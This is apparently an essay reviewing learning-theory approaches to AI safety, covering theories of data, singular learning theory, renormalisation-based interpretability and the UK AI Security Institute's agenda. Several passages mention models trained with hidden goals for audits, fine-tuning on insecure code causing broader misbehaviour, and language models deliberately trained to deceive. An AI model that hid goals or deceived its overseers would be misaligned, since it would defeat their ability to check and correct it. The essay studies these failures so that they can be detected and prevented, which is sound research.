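By 2016, researchers had shown that ordinary networks can fit completely random labels, even though nothing learned from such labels generalises. A theory that ignores the data therefore cannot explain why networks generalise when the labels are real. Some people conclude that the field needs a theory of data instead of a theory of learning. Sceptics reply that the learner matters too, since a rock learns nothing from any amount of text. Simon and colleagues want both a theory of data and a theory of learning.

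They are hopeful because different kinds of natural data share features. Word frequencies follow a power law in many languages, and so do the spectra of many images and sounds. Networks trained on different data also develop similar representations, even when one learns from images and another from text, and the similarity increases as the networks improve. However, Simon and colleagues note that the apparent convergence depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

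The word-embedding theory shows that a few statistics of real text can be enough to predict a representation. To test how far this extends, researchers could generate artificial text that matches natural text in only those statistics, train a language model on each kind of text, and compare the two models. Any differences between them would point to something the theory leaves out.

Simon and colleagues propose predicting the exponents of scaling laws from measurements of the data, which no theory can yet do reliably in realistic settings. The superposition model predicts an exponent for width close to the measured one, but it predicts almost the same exponent for very different feature frequencies, so this match is not evidence for a theory of data.

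For safety, the most useful test would concern fine-tuning. Learning to write Ruby obviously has more in common with learning to write Python than with designing a jet turbine, but nobody can calculate this from the tasks alone. A theory that could do so might also predict whether training a model on insecure code will make it misbehave on other tasks.

### The wrong level of description

Hendrycks and Hiscott's weather analogy supports learning mechanics more than it supports their conclusion. Forecasters ignore individual molecules, but they use equations of fluid flow, which physicists can derive by averaging over molecules. Learning mechanics also aims at equations for averages. The analogy is a better argument against tracing every circuit, but it does not rule out explaining one dangerous behaviour without explaining the rest of the model.

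Researchers could compare levels of description directly by hiding goals in some models and giving the same models to several teams. One team could only converse with the models, another could also use probes and steering vectors, and a third could also trace circuits. Each team would then predict how the models behave in rare situations it had not seen. If tracing circuits did not improve the predictions, Hendrycks and Hiscott would have a strong case. Anthropic ran a similar audit in 2025, but researchers would need many models to separate the value of the tools from the skill of the teams.

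Learning mechanics needs a different test because it does not describe individual circuits. Researchers could save snapshots of a model during training and check whether an aggregate quantity, such as the curvature of the loss, changes before a harmful behaviour appears in ordinary tests. If conversations with the snapshots warned of the behaviour just as early, the aggregate quantity would add little.

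### Arriving too late

In December 2025, the DeepMind team considered it likely enough that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities, would arrive within two to five years that they favoured work that would produce results by then, which means by some point between late 2027 and late 2030. Simon and colleagues expect a theory to solve their ten open problems within a decade, by about 2036. If both estimates are right, most of the theory will come too late for the systems that most worry the DeepMind team.

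Some theory has reached practice within a few years. The first demonstrations of muP on large language models came four years after the neural tangent kernel, and sparse autoencoders reached language models a year after the toy model of superposition. But a theory of deception would have much further to go before reaching practice than either of these did.

Simon and colleagues also consider whether AI might work out the theory before people do. They think major progress is more likely to come from people working with AI, and that anyone who does not trust AI systems to police themselves will need a theory that people can follow. That need is a good reason to want the theory, but it does not speed up its development.

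The speed of progress on the ten problems will provide some evidence. By the end of 2027, it should be clear whether any of them has led to a tool that safety teams use on new models, and whether AI systems can derive results that people can check and experiments confirm. The objection also depends on how AI changes. A theory of gradient descent that arrived in 2032 would be useful if companies still trained their models that way, but a theory of one kind of transformer might not be.

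### Singular learning theory

Some groups are betting that theory can help with safety in time. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, measures how complex a solution is by how precisely its weights need to be set. Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε, apart from a logarithmic factor, it shrinks as

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

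where λ is the learning coefficient. Suppose a network has two weights, a and b, and each must equal 1. If the loss is (a − 1)² + (b − 1)², the good settings fill a circle whose area is proportional to ε, so λ = 1. If only the product ab must equal 1, the perfect settings form a curve. The good settings form a strip around it whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ = ½. The second network has as many weights as the first but is simpler in this sense.

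A Bayesian learner, which weighs all possible settings by how well they explain the data, prefers the solution with the lowest value of

nL + λ ln n

where n is the number of examples and L is the average loss. Take a simple solution with L = 0.10 and λ = 5, and a complex one with L = 0.05 and λ = 20. The learner prefers the simple solution up to about 2,300 examples and then switches to the complex one. Supporters of developmental interpretability, a research programme based on this theory, see training as a series of such switches. They hope to detect each one by estimating λ near the current weights, even if the loss barely changes.

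Simon and colleagues welcome the programme as pursuing the same goal with different tools. The programme's main weakness is the step from Bayesian learning to gradient descent. The switch in the example happens because the learner sees more data, whereas a deep linear network learns in stages on a fixed dataset because its weights start small. Stages in training are therefore not evidence for the Bayesian explanation. A change in λ also shows that something in the network has changed, but not what. The theory would be much more convincing if λ predicted a change in behaviour that simpler measurements missed.

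### Scale-aware interpretability

In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) want to develop interpretability tools from renormalisation, much as the superposition model led to sparse autoencoders. Renormalisation is a set of methods physicists use to find out which details of a system still matter when they view it more coarsely.

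For example, suppose each tiny magnet in a chain tends to point the same way as its neighbours, with a correlation of 0.8 between neighbours. If we ignore every second magnet, the remaining neighbours have a correlation of 0.8² = 0.64. Repeating this gives 0.41, then 0.17, then 0.03, so the link between neighbours soon stops mattering. Physicists call such a detail irrelevant. In contrast, the effect of a weak external magnetic field on each remaining magnet nearly doubles in the first step, because the ignored magnets pass on its influence. The field is therefore relevant, and a coarse description has to include it.

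Greenspan and colleagues hope to sort a network's features in the same way and to prove that the discarded ones cannot change some safety-related behaviour by more than a stated amount. Sparse autoencoders cannot give such a guarantee, but the features they find do depend on scale. As the dictionary grows, a latent for scientists may split into separate latents for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. The group plans to build a toy model of how features combine at different scales, and then a general tool based on it.

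Physicists can usually define scale by distance or energy, but nobody knows the right scale for a neural network, and Greenspan and colleagues concede that finding one may take experiments. They suggest that features accounting for little variance might be ignored. But Lampinen and colleagues found that a feature with about 5% of the variance completely controlled one of a network's answers, so ranking features by variance alone would give false reassurance. Greenspan and colleagues do warn of "dangerously irrelevant" features, which shrink in the coarse description but still affect large-scale behaviour. They also expect proofs to work first in toy models and perhaps to weaken in realistic ones, which again raises the question of whether simple models are representative.

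### The UK AI Security Institute's questions

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) includes learning theory in its agenda for alignment research. Its *Learning Theory* treats many alignment failures as failures of learning, in which a model does well on its training data but acts unsafely in another setting. The institute wants to know which quantities would show during training that a model is heading towards such a failure, and whether developers could then prevent it. It suggests the learning coefficient as one candidate.

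The agenda calls for researchers to examine the assumptions behind existing models of training, including the linear networks of Saxe and colleagues, and to list systematically the ways real training differs from the theory, such as momentum, normalisation and the noise from small batches. For each difference, researchers would either explain its effect or give reasonable assurance that it doesn't matter. Reinforcement learning is another gap, because the data change as the model improves.

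AISI also asks for the simplest toy settings in which a failure outside the training data is the most likely result of training. The two-weight linear model of emergent misalignment is an easy example if its stronger signal is a shortcut, its weaker one is the intended signal, and the two always agree in training. The weights are again 0.4 and 0.2, and the shortcut contributes 0.8 to the output while the intended signal contributes 0.2. If the shortcut later reverses, the output changes from 1 to −0.8 + 0.2 = −0.6, which has the wrong sign. A toy setting for deception would have to be much richer. Researchers have deliberately trained language models to deceive, but a solvable model would have to show deception arising from ordinary training, and under what conditions.
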